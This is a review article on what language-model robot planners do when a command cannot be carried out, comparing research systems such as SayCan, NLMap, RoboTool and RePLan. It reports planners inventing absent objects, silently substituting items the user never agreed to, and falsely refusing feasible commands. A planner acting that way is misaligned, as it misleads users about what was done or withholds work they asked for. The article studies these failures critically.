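# What language-model robot planners do when a command cannot be carried out: inventing, substituting, improvising or declining

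## When a robot is asked for something it cannot do

A robot planner is software that turns a command in ordinary language into steps a robot can perform. Since about 2022, many research groups have built planners around large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models contain a lot of everyday knowledge about kitchens, laundry and offices that engineers would otherwise have to write down by hand. Some commands are infeasible, meaning that the robot cannot carry them out as given. The requested object may be missing, or the action may be beyond this robot or any robot. Planners respond to infeasible commands in different ways.

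A robot may be asked to "bring me a glass of milk" in a kitchen that has milk and cups but no glass. Its planner may write a plan that includes a glass anyway: open the cupboard, pick up the glass, pour the milk. Researchers call the invented glass an object hallucination. Depending on the rest of the robot, the program may halt with an error or the gripper may close on air. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of planners in simulated homes, gives the example of a command to put the knives in a dishwasher that does not exist. In that example, the robot might leave sharp knives in an empty cabinet or press against a bare wall.

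The planner may instead make a silent substitution, pouring the milk into a cup and delivering it without comment. Most people would not mind the cup, but Chakraborty and colleagues report a much worse substitution, turning on the shower because there is no washing machine. Announced substitution is the same except that the planner tells the user. The milk example comes from *AutoGPT+P* (Birr, Pohl and colleagues, 2024), which describes a planner that proposes the cup as a replacement when it detects no glass.

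The robot can also look in other rooms or report that there is no glass. It might include a question in the report. In *OntoPlan* (2026), for example, the planner fails to find a skateboard in the living rooms and asks the user whether it might be somewhere else. Refusing, reporting the problem and asking a question all count as abstention because the robot withholds the requested action.

Sometimes the glass is there but the robot cannot perform a necessary action, such as opening the milk carton with its gripper. Birr and colleagues' planner can ask a person to open it. A planner might also improvise a workaround, which achieves the same goal in a different way, such as having the robot cut the carton with a knife.

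### Kinds of infeasible command

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) identify eight categories of commands on which a planner should abstain. Four describe commands that the robot cannot carry out. "Give me the rubber duck" fails when the scene contains no duck. "Does the orange smell bad?" fails because the robot has a camera and a gripper but no sense of smell. "Put the keyboard inside the cup" fails because a keyboard does not fit in a cup. "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" fails because the robot cannot meet both requirements at once.

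This particular robot cannot tell what the orange smells like, but one with a chemical sensor could. Similarly, a stronger arm could lift a heavier crate, and a longer one could reach a higher shelf. But no change of hardware would let a robot put the keyboard into the cup. So it can make sense to hand a job to a person or another machine when it exceeds the robot's strength, reach or senses, but if the command is physically impossible, the only useful reply is to explain the problem or ask what the user wanted to achieve.

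The other four categories in Yeke and colleagues' scheme cover commands that are not infeasible in the way that the request for the missing duck is. With two matching bowls on the table, "pick up the red bowl" is ambiguous. "Hand me my favorite drink" depends on a preference the robot does not know, and "move that over there" leaves out both the object and the place. The robot would be physically able to act on these three commands once it had the missing information. "Turn off the monitor" needs no action if the monitor is already off.

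### Absent objects and unseen ones

An object can also be out of view but still in the house. If the glass is in the dishwasher, the robot sees the same thing it would see in a kitchen with no glass, but the right response is different.

In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) observe that household robots rarely have accurate beliefs about their surroundings. An object that the robot remembers on the countertop may since have been moved to a cabinet, replaced with a similar item, or taken away. The robot should search for an object that has moved, use a substitute for one that has been replaced, and recognise that it cannot complete this part of the goal if the object is gone. The researchers deliberately separate these situations in their simulated homes. In some versions of a task, the object is inside a closed container. For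 example, a jug the robot remembers on the dining table is in the fridge. In other versions, the object is gone and there is no suitable substitute. Muriki and colleagues say the robot should then search the plausible places, report that the object is unavailable, and finish the rest of the task.

Planning for an unseen object is a well-defined problem. *Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search* (2026) handles it with a "find" action. To find a mug, the robot tries one shelf, then the sofa, then a second shelf, in an order set by a learned search policy. The planner accounts for the expected effort of the search, so it can weigh a long hunt for the mug against its other tasks. The paper uses "missing" to mean that the robot does not know where the object is. If the house contains no mug, the robot will search every place on its list without finding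 one, and adding more places would not help.

A robot can only conclude that an object is missing after failing to find it in one place after another, so the system has to decide when to stop searching. If it stops too early, the robot declines a command it could have carried out, which is a false refusal, and if it never stops, the robot keeps opening the same cupboards. A planner that works from a single photograph cannot search, so it has to treat anything outside the picture as absent. Yeke and colleagues, who use single photographs, reduce this problem by asking for objects that would be surprising in the kind of room shown, which are less likely to be just out of frame.

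### How a planner works

A planner receives the command together with a scene description, often a list of facts about the robot's surroundings. In Chakraborty and colleagues' setup, a perception program converts the camera image into text that names each object, its present state and the states it could take, such as a fridge that is closed and could be open. Yeke and colleagues give their planners the image itself. Muriki and colleagues give theirs a stored memory of where objects are, what is inside what, and which things are open or closed. The robot revises this memory as it moves about, and their tests include cases where the memory is wrong at the start.

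The planner usually also needs to know the robot's skills, which are the actions it can already perform, such as picking up a cup or going to a room. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) describes a planner for a team of different robots. The model's prompt lists the available skills and locations, along with the rules for using them. This text comes from the same specifications that the control software enforces, so the rules in the prompt match the ones applied to the robots.

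Birr and colleagues distinguish four ways of using a language model to plan a robot's actions. In the first, the system scores every available skill at each step and picks the one with the best score. In the second, the model writes the whole plan at once. In the third, it writes one step, receives feedback on it, and then writes the next. In the fourth, the model translates the command into a formal goal, and a program called a symbolic planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to that goal.

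Several of the experiments on infeasible commands score formal goals directly. Chakraborty and colleagues use two types, node goals and edge goals. A node goal is a pair (object, state), for instance (fridge, closed). An edge goal is a triple (object, relation, object), so the milk command might become (milk, inside, glass) and (glass, next to, user). Other programs then work out the actions and movements from these goals, so a mistake in the goals affects both. A goal that names a glass is a mistake if the kitchen has none.

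The language model usually does not drive the motors. In *Physical Agentic AI*, only a separate piece of conventional code may set a robot moving, and small adapter programs turn each skill into commands for the particular machine. Google's commercial planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, divides the work similarly. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how it takes in video, audio or text, plans a task in several steps, calls software tools, and hands the movement to a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a second model that turns camera images and a short command directly into arm movements. The paper also announces a benchmark, part of which tests whether a model can judge physical feasibility and ask a person for clarification.

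The form of a planner's output affects how an invented object is detected. A symbolic planner works under the closed-world assumption, meaning that it treats anything not on its list of objects as nonexistent. If asked for a glass that is not on the list, it returns no plan. Birr and colleagues reasonably treat this as a limitation, because the planner stops in the same way whether the glass is absent or merely in the next room, and offers the user nothing. But stopping does keep the robot from acting on an invented object. A free-text plan has no such check, so the mistake may be noticed only when the robot reaches for the glass.

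### Why planners tend to produce a plan

Developers mostly train language models to do what the user asks. Chakraborty and colleagues describe most current models as optimised to complete tasks under ideal conditions, which would not include being asked for a glass in a kitchen that has none. Later training on human preferences can strengthen this tendency to comply. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate a model's answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so training rewards a plausible fabrication more than an admission that the model does not know. That argument concerns answers to questions. It probably also applies to planners built on the same models, although a robot's plan, unlike a chat answer, is carried out in the physical world.

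Ordinary commands also leave a lot out. "Write an email" doesn't mention a computer or a keyboard, and a planner is useful because it fills these in. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that planners invent objects for the same reason. Laundry and washing machines usually appear together in a language model's training text, so when a command concerns dirty clothes, the planner may include a washing machine in the goal even if the scene description doesn't list one. If they are right, it will be hard to stop planners from inventing objects without also making them worse at filling in what commands leave out.

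The instructions and the output format also affect what the model does. In their default prompt, Yeke and colleagues tell the model that it is a robot, list what it can do, and ask for a concise, "action-oriented" account of how it would complete the task. The prompt does not mention declining. An output format that consists only of goals also leaves little room to decline. The model can return an empty list, but the user cannot tell from it whether the glass is missing or the software has crashed.

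Scoring can also discourage a planner from declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews the tests that developers most often use to compare language models and finds that nearly all of them mark answers simply right or wrong. Under such marking, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero. Robot benchmarks can have the same effect. If every command in a test is feasible, a planner can only lose points by declining. Even Muriki and colleagues, who deliberately include absent objects, drop the requirements that depend on those objects and score the rest. A planner therefore gains no points for telling the user about the missing jug, although their efficiency measure does penalise one that goes on searching.

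### Conditions for accepting a command

Robots that decline commands are older than language-model planners. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, set out five kinds of condition that should hold before a robot accepts a command to do some action X:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do X.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do X, both now and normally.
3. Goal priority and timing: it is able to do X at this moment.
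4. Social role and obligation: its role obliges it to do X.
5. Normative permissibility: doing X breaks no normative principle.

The first two matter most for infeasible commands. A robot in a kitchen without a glass knows how to fetch one and normally could, but cannot now. The robot with the orange was never able to smell. Briggs and Scheutz ask about "now" and "normally" separately, and the answers lead to different replies. The user who wanted a glass might try again after the dishwasher has finished, but asking the other robot again would not help.

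Briggs and Scheutz's software runs its checks in a fixed order. After recognising a command, it looks for a stored script or plan that would achieve the result. If it finds none, the robot replies, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that." Briggs and Scheutz add that such a robot should also consider whether it could learn the task, from whom, and how long that would take. If there is a script, the software checks whether the robot is obliged to act, whether the action is permissible, and then whether the attempt has failed. After a failure, the robot states the cause if it is known, and otherwise says only, "Sorry, I cannot do that."

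In the demonstration, a Nao, a small humanoid robot, stood at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, it answered that it could not because there was no support ahead. The person repeated the command, and the robot objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the command again, and the robot walked. Because the robot had given its reason, the person could address the problem. Similarly, a robot that answers "There is no glass" lets the user reply that a cup will do.

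*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same line of research, concentrates on commands that would break a norm or harm someone, which belong under the fifth condition. For the first condition, the 2015 system had an advantage over language-model planners because it searched a fixed store of scripts, and the search failed if no script matched the command. A language model can nearly always write a few plausible steps for fetching a glass, so the signal that something is wrong has to come from its prompt, its training or the software around it.

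## Planners that could only choose from a list of actions

In 2022 a large language model could already write a sensible plan for most household tasks, but a robot could perform only the skills its engineers had given it, and the model usually had no information about what was in the room. Several early systems dealt with this by making the planner choose each step from a list of permitted actions. This stops the planner from calling on a skill the robot lacks. But when nothing on the list fits the command, the planner may substitute another listed action, possibly without any part of the system checking whether the user would accept it.

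### Swapping a step for the most similar permitted one

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), Huang, Abbeel and colleagues asked whether models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could plan household tasks with no further training. They used VirtualHome, a simulated home where a character follows short instructions such as "open fridge". The simulator supports 42 types of action, which combine with its objects to give 47,522 permitted steps. A language model's wording often matches none of these steps. If the model writes "microwave the chocolate milk", for example, the simulator recognises neither the action nor the object.

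The researchers therefore translated each step as soon as GPT-3 had written it. A second, smaller language model turns a phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding, and phrases with similar meanings get similar embeddings. For a proposed step *a* and a permitted step *b*, with embeddings f(a) and f(b), the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = f(a) · f(b) / (‖f(a)‖ ‖f(b)‖)

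The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the phrases have little in common. The program compares the proposed step with all 47,522 permitted ones and takes the best match, after a small adjustment that favours phrases to which GPT-3 assigned a high probability. It then replaces the original step in the prompt with the permitted one, so GPT-3 generates the next step as if the replacement were its own output.

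Suppose GPT-3 writes "grab glass" and the list contains no drinking glass. If "grab cup" had a similarity of 0.80 and "grab eyeglasses" 0.85 (invented numbers), the program would pick the eyeglasses, because it compares the wording of actions and not what the objects are for. GPT-3 would then continue from a plan in which the character is holding eyeglasses, and might well have the character put them on.

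Huang and colleagues' program ends the plan if the best score is below a threshold. This is meant to catch steps beyond the robot's abilities, but it works only if nothing on the list resembles the impossible step. A request for a glass would easily pass the threshold if the list had a cup. When the program does stop, it doesn't tell the user why.

Some published sample plans drift to a different task. For "Hang pictures", GPT-3 without translation walks to a box of pictures and hangs them on the wall. With translation, it picks up some keys and puts them on a hanger, the same plan it produces for "Hang keys". The paper prints only the translated steps, so it is unclear whether the similarity search replaced pictures with keys or GPT-3 wrote "keys" itself, perhaps influenced by the example plan in its prompt. Similarly, the translated plan for "Pick up toys" ends with washing a toy.

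The researchers tested 88 tasks. They counted a plan as executable if the simulator could interpret every step and each step was possible at that point. For example, the fridge had to be open before the milk could be taken out. Ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task, and the researchers called the share of "yes" answers correctness.

| Model | Executable, free text | Executable, translated | Correct, free text | Correct, translated |
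|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 7.8% | 73.1% | 77.9% | 66.1% |
| Codex (12 billion parameters) | 18.1% | 78.6% | 64.9% | 54.9% |

Codex is a related OpenAI model trained on program code. The "translated" columns also include two other improvements. The program chooses a similar task as the example in the prompt, and it corrects each step before the model writes the next. With those improvements but no translation, 36% of GPT-3's plans were executable, so translation accounts for about half of the 73%.

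The gain in executability is very large. The loss in correctness is less certain, since the standard errors for GPT-3 are 6.4 and 8.4 percentage points, but Codex lost about as much. Huang and colleagues traced the loss to two main problems. The translator handled compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" badly, and some plans ended too early, partly because the simulator lacked a necessary action or object. People who wrote plans within the simulator's restrictions scored only 70% for correctness, so some of the loss probably comes from the limits of the list.

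Executability alone can also be misleading. The larger version of GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, produced executable plans 39% of the time, mostly by ignoring the task and repeating the example from the prompt. The experiment doesn't measure how the system handles an absent object, because GPT-3 received no scene description and the judges considered whether the steps could complete the task "in any reasonable scenario".

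### SayCan: multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, brought in information about the robot's surroundings. Their system, SayCan, controlled a one-armed robot on wheels in an office kitchen. Instead of letting the language model write a step and then looking for a match, SayCan takes the description of each available skill, such as "pick up the apple", and asks how probable the model finds it as the next line of the plan. It multiplies this by the skill's affordance, which here means the estimated chance that the skill will succeed now:

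score(skill) = p(description | command, steps so far) × p(success | current state, skill)

The robot performs the highest-scoring skill, adds its description to the prompt, and scores all the options again. It stops when "done" scores highest.

Ahn and colleagues justify the multiplication by assuming that a skill that fails makes no progress on the command, and that a skill that succeeds makes progress with a probability equal to the language model's score. The product is then proportional to the chance that the skill helps. But the score reflects how well a line of text fits the prompt, so a line naming a different drink can score well after a request for cola even if this user would refuse that drink.

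The affordance is calculated differently for each type of action. For picking things up, the team used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, to train a network that estimates the robot's chance of success from the camera image. They rescaled the estimate so that 0.2 or less becomes 0 and 0.5 or more becomes 1. Putting an object down always has an affordance of 1. For going to an object, the affordance depends on the distance to the object's location, which the team assumed the robot already knew. If someone has taken the last cola, the robot can therefore still drive to the cola's usual spot, and "pick up the cola" gets a low affordance only once the robot is there.

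The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks for a cola, and the robot drives to the counter where the cola should be. The cola is gone, but there is a lemonade.

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the cola | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| pick up the lemonade | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| pick up the sponge | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 |
| done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

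The robot picks up the lemonade, which is a silent substitution. The language model scored the cola six times as high as the lemonade, but multiplying the cola's score by zero eliminates it, and the lemonade scores far higher than the remaining options. The robot would then bring the lemonade to the user and put it down.

Ahn and colleagues gave "done" a fixed affordance of 0.1 so that planning would end when no skill was feasible. In the example, planning would end if the lemonade were missing too, because the combined score for "done" is 0.005 and the sponge's is 0.0009. With the lemonade on the counter, the planner would choose "done" only if the language model scored it more than nine times as high as the lemonade. The option to stop therefore keeps the robot from fetching an irrelevant item such as the sponge, but does little to prevent a plausible substitution such as the lemonade.

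Raising the affordance of "done" to 1 would not help here either, because its product would be 0.05 and the lemonade would still score higher. The language model would have to assign "done" a higher probability, which depends heavily on the prompt. In a text-only test on 50 instructions, the model with no examples planned 52% correctly when it did not have to end the plan, but only 10% when it did. With all 17 examples from the final prompt, it planned 88% correctly either way. The model clearly learned to use "done" from the examples, which all use it after a completed task and never show a command being declined. A user who heard "done" would also be unable to tell whether the robot had completed the task or stopped without completing it.

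In a mock kitchen, SayCan planned correctly for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74% successfully. Without affordances, it planned only 67% correctly. In the same test, a method close to that of Huang and colleagues, in which the model writes freely and a program maps each step to the nearest skill, planned 74% correctly. The difference was greatest for commands given in varying situations, such as when the robot was already holding the can it had to put down. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 36% for nearest-skill matching and 18% without affordances.

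These results show that knowing the current state helps a planner choose among possible actions. They do not establish how often the lemonade case would occur, because none of the seven groups of instructions was designed around an absent object.

### Inner Monologue: telling the planner what went wrong

SayCan could not easily react when a skill failed despite a high affordance. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, added text feedback to the prompt as the robot worked. The feedback could be a note that the last step had failed, a list of the objects in view, or an answer from a person.

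In one demonstration, the robot was told to put any two blocks in a purple bowl. The researchers had deliberately made the purple block too heavy for it. After the robot tried and failed to pick up the block, the planner received the hint "the purple block is too heavy". The planner then proposed to "find a lighter block" and completed the task. Its prompt contained no example of this kind.

The hint helped a good deal because it gave the planner the cause of the failure, though the planner still had to work out that a different block would solve the problem. A robot that learns only that its grasp failed might reasonably try again, as the team's kitchen robot usually does in the example plans. The planner was also free to choose a different block, because the user had asked for any two. If the user had asked for the purple block, the same proposal would have been a substitution, though an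 announced one if the robot had put it to the user first.

A single demonstration also gives no success rate. Huang and colleagues say that behaviours like this one varied in consistency when the prompt had no similar examples.

The experiments measured recovery from ordinary failures. Over 120 runs in the kitchen, in some of which people interfered to make skills fail, SayCan succeeded 30.8% of the time. Giving the planner a list of visible objects and reports of whether each skill had succeeded raised this to 60.4%. On tasks that combined driving and handling objects, success when people interfered rose from 0% to 75%. The commands could still be carried out after the interference, so the planner had to try again or choose another skill but never had to conclude that a task was impossible.

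The kitchen prompt includes some substitutions. In one example, the user asks for a fruit, and the robot looks for an orange, learns that the scene contains an apple and a Red Bull, and picks up the apple. In another, the user asks it to move a drink, and the robot looks for water but chooses grapefruit soda instead. Both choices fit the request, since an apple is a fruit and grapefruit soda is a drink. But the prompt has no example in which the user asks for a specific object that is missing, and none in which the robot declines. A planner might also substitute another object when the user asks specifically for an orange.

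Huang and colleagues report that the planner sometimes ignored feedback and proposed skills involving objects that were not in the scene. They do not say how often this happened. Faulty vision is unlikely to explain the errors in the kitchen, where a person supplied the object lists.

Automatic vision would have added errors. The researchers compared two object detectors on ten kitchen runs. ViLD found 72% of the objects present. MDETR found 87.5%, but only 39.6% of its detections were right. The objects ViLD missed could lead a planner to refuse commands it could carry out, and MDETR's false detections could send the robot to fetch something that isn't there.

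### NLMap: asking whether the object is there

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Open-vocabulary Queryable Scene Representations for Real World Planning*, gave SayCan a way to check for an object before planning. Their addition, NLMap, works in four steps:

1. The robot explores the room once. For everything that looks like an object, it stores a position and a numerical description of the image.
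2. When a command arrives, a language model lists the objects it might involve. For "wipe the table", these could be a table, a napkin, a sponge and a towel.
3. The system compares each name with the stored images and combines evidence from several views. It treats an object as present if the result passes a threshold.
4. The planner receives the command along with the objects found, and the system builds a list of possible skills from those same objects.

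The planner's prompt also includes five examples of declining, in which a necessary object is missing and the robot explains that it will do nothing and outputs "done". In one, the user asks for an orange when there is none. The model therefore writes out a reason, but the plan contains only "done", so a user who sees just the plan would not learn that the orange was missing. In another, the user asks the robot to put a knife and a banana on the table. There is no banana, so the robot doesn't bring the knife either. Muriki and colleagues would want it to bring the knife, since their tests reward finishing the feasible part of a command.

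Chen and colleagues first tested the planner on text alone. They paired each of 40 instructions with two object lists, one complete and one missing a necessary object. The planner succeeded on 85% of the complete lists and 60% of the incomplete ones, where the only correct answer was to output "done" immediately. The lists were accurate, so the 40% failure rate on incomplete lists comes from the language model and its prompt. That rate does not measure how often the planner invented an object, because a plan that fetched a sensible substitute would also have counted as a failure.

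The researchers attribute the gap to language models' difficulty with negation. The examples in the prompt may also have contributed. In one, the only snack on the list is a Twix, but the plan also fetches dried fruit. In another, the list includes a coke can, but the robot goes to find a Sprite. Examples like these could lead a model to plan with objects that aren't on the list. Chen and colleagues do not report a test with corrected examples.

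The researchers then removed items such as the apple, the cola and some chips from a real office kitchen and gave the robot 15 commands. The planner produced the right plan for 67% of them, but the full system completed only six (40%). Five of the nine failures (56%) were caused by false detections, in which the robot detected an object that was not there. The researchers put ordinary SayCan's success rate on this test at zero, because it cannot detect that an object is missing.

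That 40% is low, but it is better than a system that could not detect the problem at all, and the check only slightly reduced success on ordinary commands. On 20 of them, SayCan with NLMap succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 65% for SayCan alone, which had the advantage of being given the true object locations. A stricter detection threshold should reduce false detections, but the system would also miss more objects that are present. In a separate test with 50 common objects, some deliberately removed, the object check was right 82% of the time in one kitchen and 64% in another.

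NLMap still relies on nearest-match selection. It can produce a skill called "pick up the red can", but the robot has learned to pick up only certain objects. The system therefore uses CLIP, a model that relates text to images, to find the learned skill with the closest description, in this case "pick up coke can". This works well if the red can is a cola, but if it holds tomato soup, the robot may use a skill it learned for a different object, even though the written plan names the right object.

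### What later planners changed

Later planners mostly let the language model write the plan, or at least the goal, instead of scoring a fixed list of actions. Birr and colleagues describe systems that add the detected objects to the prompt and tell the model to use only those, and systems that have the model write code and return any error messages to it. Other systems, including OntoPlan and SG-CoT, check the command against a stored record of the scene.

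A model that writes freely can explain that there is no cola and offer the lemonade, which SayCan's scoring could not do. It can also write "pick up the cola" even though there is none, just as the planners that Chakraborty and colleagues tested included the missing washing machine in their plans.

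## Robots that improvise with tools when the direct action fails

A robot may see the object its user asked for but be unable to get it. A milk carton may be out of the arm's reach, or a kettle may block the microwave door. In Inner Monologue's demonstration, the planner chose a lighter block when the original was too heavy. A planner can also keep the original object and improvise, for example by dragging the carton closer with a hammer or moving the kettle first.

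### RoboTool: a surfboard as a bridge

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models*, built a planner called RoboTool and tested it on six tasks that the robots could not do without tools. A robot arm had to get hold of a milk carton and a can and press a button, all out of reach. A four-legged robot had to cross a gap between two sofas, climb onto a sofa too high for it, and lift a cube too heavy for it to push. Each robot had only five skills, such as walking to a position or pushing an object to one. There was no skill for building a bridge, so the planner had to build one by combining pushes and walks.

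RoboTool has four stages, each a separate use of GPT-4. In the sofa-gap task they work like this:

1. The Analyzer looks for the fact that decides whether the task is feasible. The scene description gives the positions and sizes of the sofas but never mentions a gap. The Analyzer calculates that the first sofa ends at 0.75 m and the second begins at 1.15 m, which leaves a gap of 0.4 m. The robot can cross at most 0.1 m.
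2. The Planner considers what each object could contribute. It rejects a strip of cloth as too thin and small, and chooses a surfboard that is light enough for the robot to push. The robot will push the surfboard across the gap and walk over it.
3. The Calculator works out the coordinates, including where the surfboard has to end up.
4. The Coder turns the plan and the coordinates into a Python program that calls the robot's skills.

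Xu and colleagues ran each task ten times, both with the full system and with parts removed. All rows except the last are from simulation.

| Version | Milk | Can | Button | Sofa gap | High sofa | Heavy cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RoboTool | 90% | 70% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 87% |
| No Analyzer | 0% | 40% | 20% | 100% | 70% | 20% | 42% |
| No Calculator | 0% | 10% | 80% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 25% |
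| Planner and Coder only | 0% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Coder only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 7% |
| Full RoboTool, real robots | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 77% |

The Analyzer mainly prevents the planner from choosing the wrong tool, and the Calculator prevents errors in the coordinates. In the cube task, the simpler versions usually planned to use the surfboard as a lever but did not account for the cube's weight. Their plans relied on the board lifting the cube without the robot stepping on the other end. The simulated scores for the four-legged robot are less certain than the others because they depend on people's assessment of the generated code.

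Without the Analyzer, RoboTool still crossed the sofa gap every time, but probably because it used the surfboard by default, whether or not it needed it. When Xu and colleagues narrowed the gap and lowered the high sofa so that the robot could manage without tools, the full system mostly left the tools alone, while the version without the Analyzer tended to use them anyway. The researchers did not try a wide gap with only the strip of cloth available, which would have tested whether RoboTool can determine that no available tool will work.

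The input to RoboTool's planner listed each object's position, size and physical properties, the robot's limits, and constraints such as the arm being unable to lift a paper scroll. On the real arm, a vision system located the objects, but the researchers supplied the grasp points and scripted the order of the arm's movements in two of the tasks. The real four-legged robot relied on printed tags attached to the objects and on sizes measured beforehand. RoboTool writes its whole program before the robot moves. The program can look up an object's current position, but the planner does not revise the plan if a step fails.

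*Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Models*, the project web page by Xu, Huang and colleagues, lists some failures. The arm tried to reach the milk with a pineapple toy. In the button task, it correctly assembled magnetic blocks into a stick but then let go of them. The four-legged robot tried to climb the high sofa without the boxes it needed as steps. So a planner can fail by choosing the wrong tool, misusing the right one, or not noticing that it needs one.

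### Testing which property makes a tool work

A hammer and a crowbar both have a bent end that could hook a milk carton, but the crowbar may be too heavy for the arm. Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* that RoboTool received such physical information in advance. Their method, ToolAnalogy, uses experiments in a simulator to try to discover which properties matter.

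It starts from a tool the robot can already use. In one task, a robot arm can pull a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick. When the stick is missing, the robot has to choose a substitute from a selfie stick, a walking cane, two iron crowbars and a few other objects.

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, first receives a picture of the task with the hockey stick and a description of how the arm moves. It lists properties of the stick that could affect whether the pull succeeds, such as the length of the shaft. The system repeats the query ten times and keeps the six most common properties. An editing program then makes altered copies of a 3D model of the stick, changing one property at a time, and the simulated robot tries to pull the puck with each copy. These altered sticks are the "counterfactuals" of the title. If the pull fails when the shaft is shorter, length matters, and the simulations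 also show which lengths work. Changing the shaft's length or diameter, the blade's length or angle, or the stick's mass strongly affected success. Changing the blade's width or thickness hardly affected it.

To judge the selfie stick, the system takes a depth image of it and reshapes the model of the hockey stick until it matches the image. The selfie stick passes if each property that matters is within its working range. A camera cannot measure mass, so the robot lifts the tool, estimates the mass from the load on its joints, and stops if the tool is too heavy.

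In a second task, the arm had to scoop sweets from a bowl without its usual wooden spoon. In a third, Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, needed something to stand on to reach a high shelf. Akbulut and colleagues had the real robots try the candidate objects to find out which were suitable. They measured what share of the suitable objects each method put at the top of its list.

| Method | Pulling | Scooping | Standing on something |
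|---|---|---|---|
| ToolAnalogy | 90% | 40% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with a picture of the candidates | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| CoTDet, a vision model that picks objects for tasks | 50% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Simulation with a full 3D model of every candidate | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The methods that relied on appearance often ranked the crowbars highly, although the crowbars were too heavy for the arm. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.2, because its prompt described the candidates as "suitable real-world tools" and gave no weight limit. The model might have done better if asked to check them, though giving it the objects' dimensions did not help.

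Simulation also has limits. Even with full 3D models, only half of the suitable scooping tools ranked at the top. Two of 24 objects behaved differently in reality than in simulation, a toy shoe because it bends and a metal spoon because of how its weight is distributed. ToolAnalogy also ignores friction, which a robot can't measure reliably without handling the object further.

Working ranges have a clear advantage over a ranking because a range check can reject every object in the room if all of them are useless, while a ranking always has a top item. Akbulut and colleagues included suitable tools in every task, so they did not measure how well this rejection works.

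### RePLan: looking for the cause of a failure

A robot can also try the direct action first and look for a workaround only if that fails. In *RePLan* (Skreta, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, examines the scene and reports what might have gone wrong. GPT-4 then revises the plan. RePLan has to find the cause of the failure itself, whereas Inner Monologue's planner was given the cause as a hint.

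In one simulated task, a robot arm has to find a green apple in a kitchen. It finds no apple in the cabinet and then tries the microwave, but the door won't open. The vision model detects a kettle in front of the microwave. The planner has the arm move the kettle and open the door, and the apple is inside.

RePLan gets the diagnosis by prompting the vision model with six differently worded questions about whether something in the scene is preventing the action. If an answer mentions an object that isn't on the system's list, a language model rewrites the answer with the closest object on the list. This keeps invented objects out of the plan, but it could also misidentify a real obstacle that isn't on the list. GPT-4 then reduces the answers to at most two reasons.

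Skreta and colleagues ran eight tasks ten times each. RePLan completed 86.25% of the runs, compared with 37.5% without the vision model and 32.5% without replanning. Language to Rewards, an earlier system that turns a command directly into goals for the motion software, completed 21.25%. In the apple task, success fell from 80% to 20% without the vision model, and to zero without replanning.

A wrong diagnosis can lead the robot to act on the wrong object. In one run of the apple task, three of five answers correctly identified the kettle as the problem and one identified the cabinet door, but the summary gave the cabinet door as the cause. The robot then handled the cabinet and never moved the kettle.

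If the goal is still out of reach after the plan and its revisions, RePLan's planner writes a new plan. It can do this up to *P* times, where *P* is a setting, before the system treats the task as undoable. This limit keeps the robot from trying forever, but reaching it does not establish that the task is impossible. Skreta and colleagues note that poor motion control could make a feasible task look undoable, which would lead to a false refusal.

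The prompts also tell the planner to assume that the robot "is capable of doing anything" and to leave out any reason for a failure that concerns the robot itself. This suits the eight tasks, which all have a solution. But if the kettle were too heavy for the arm, the prompts would exclude the correct diagnosis. The robot might use up its attempts on other objects and then stop without being able to tell the user what was wrong.

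### Workarounds that could not work

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on written problems about getting by with whatever is at hand, such as heating a pizza in a hotel room with an iron, foil, a hairdryer and a few other things. GPT-4 generated the full set of 1,683 problems, of which people judged 1,306 solvable and 377 unsolvable. No robot took part, so the results concern only the quality of the ideas.

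On the solvable problems, GPT-4 gave an infeasible answer 37.5% of the time and an efficient one 18.9% of the time. Of 200 infeasible answers examined, 42.4% involved using a tool in a way that could not work, such as stapling duct tape onto broken glass. Another 10.8% contained a spatial error, such as putting a shoe box inside a DVD case, and 16.9% relied on tools that the problem did not provide. A model that improvises can therefore still invent objects as part of its workaround.

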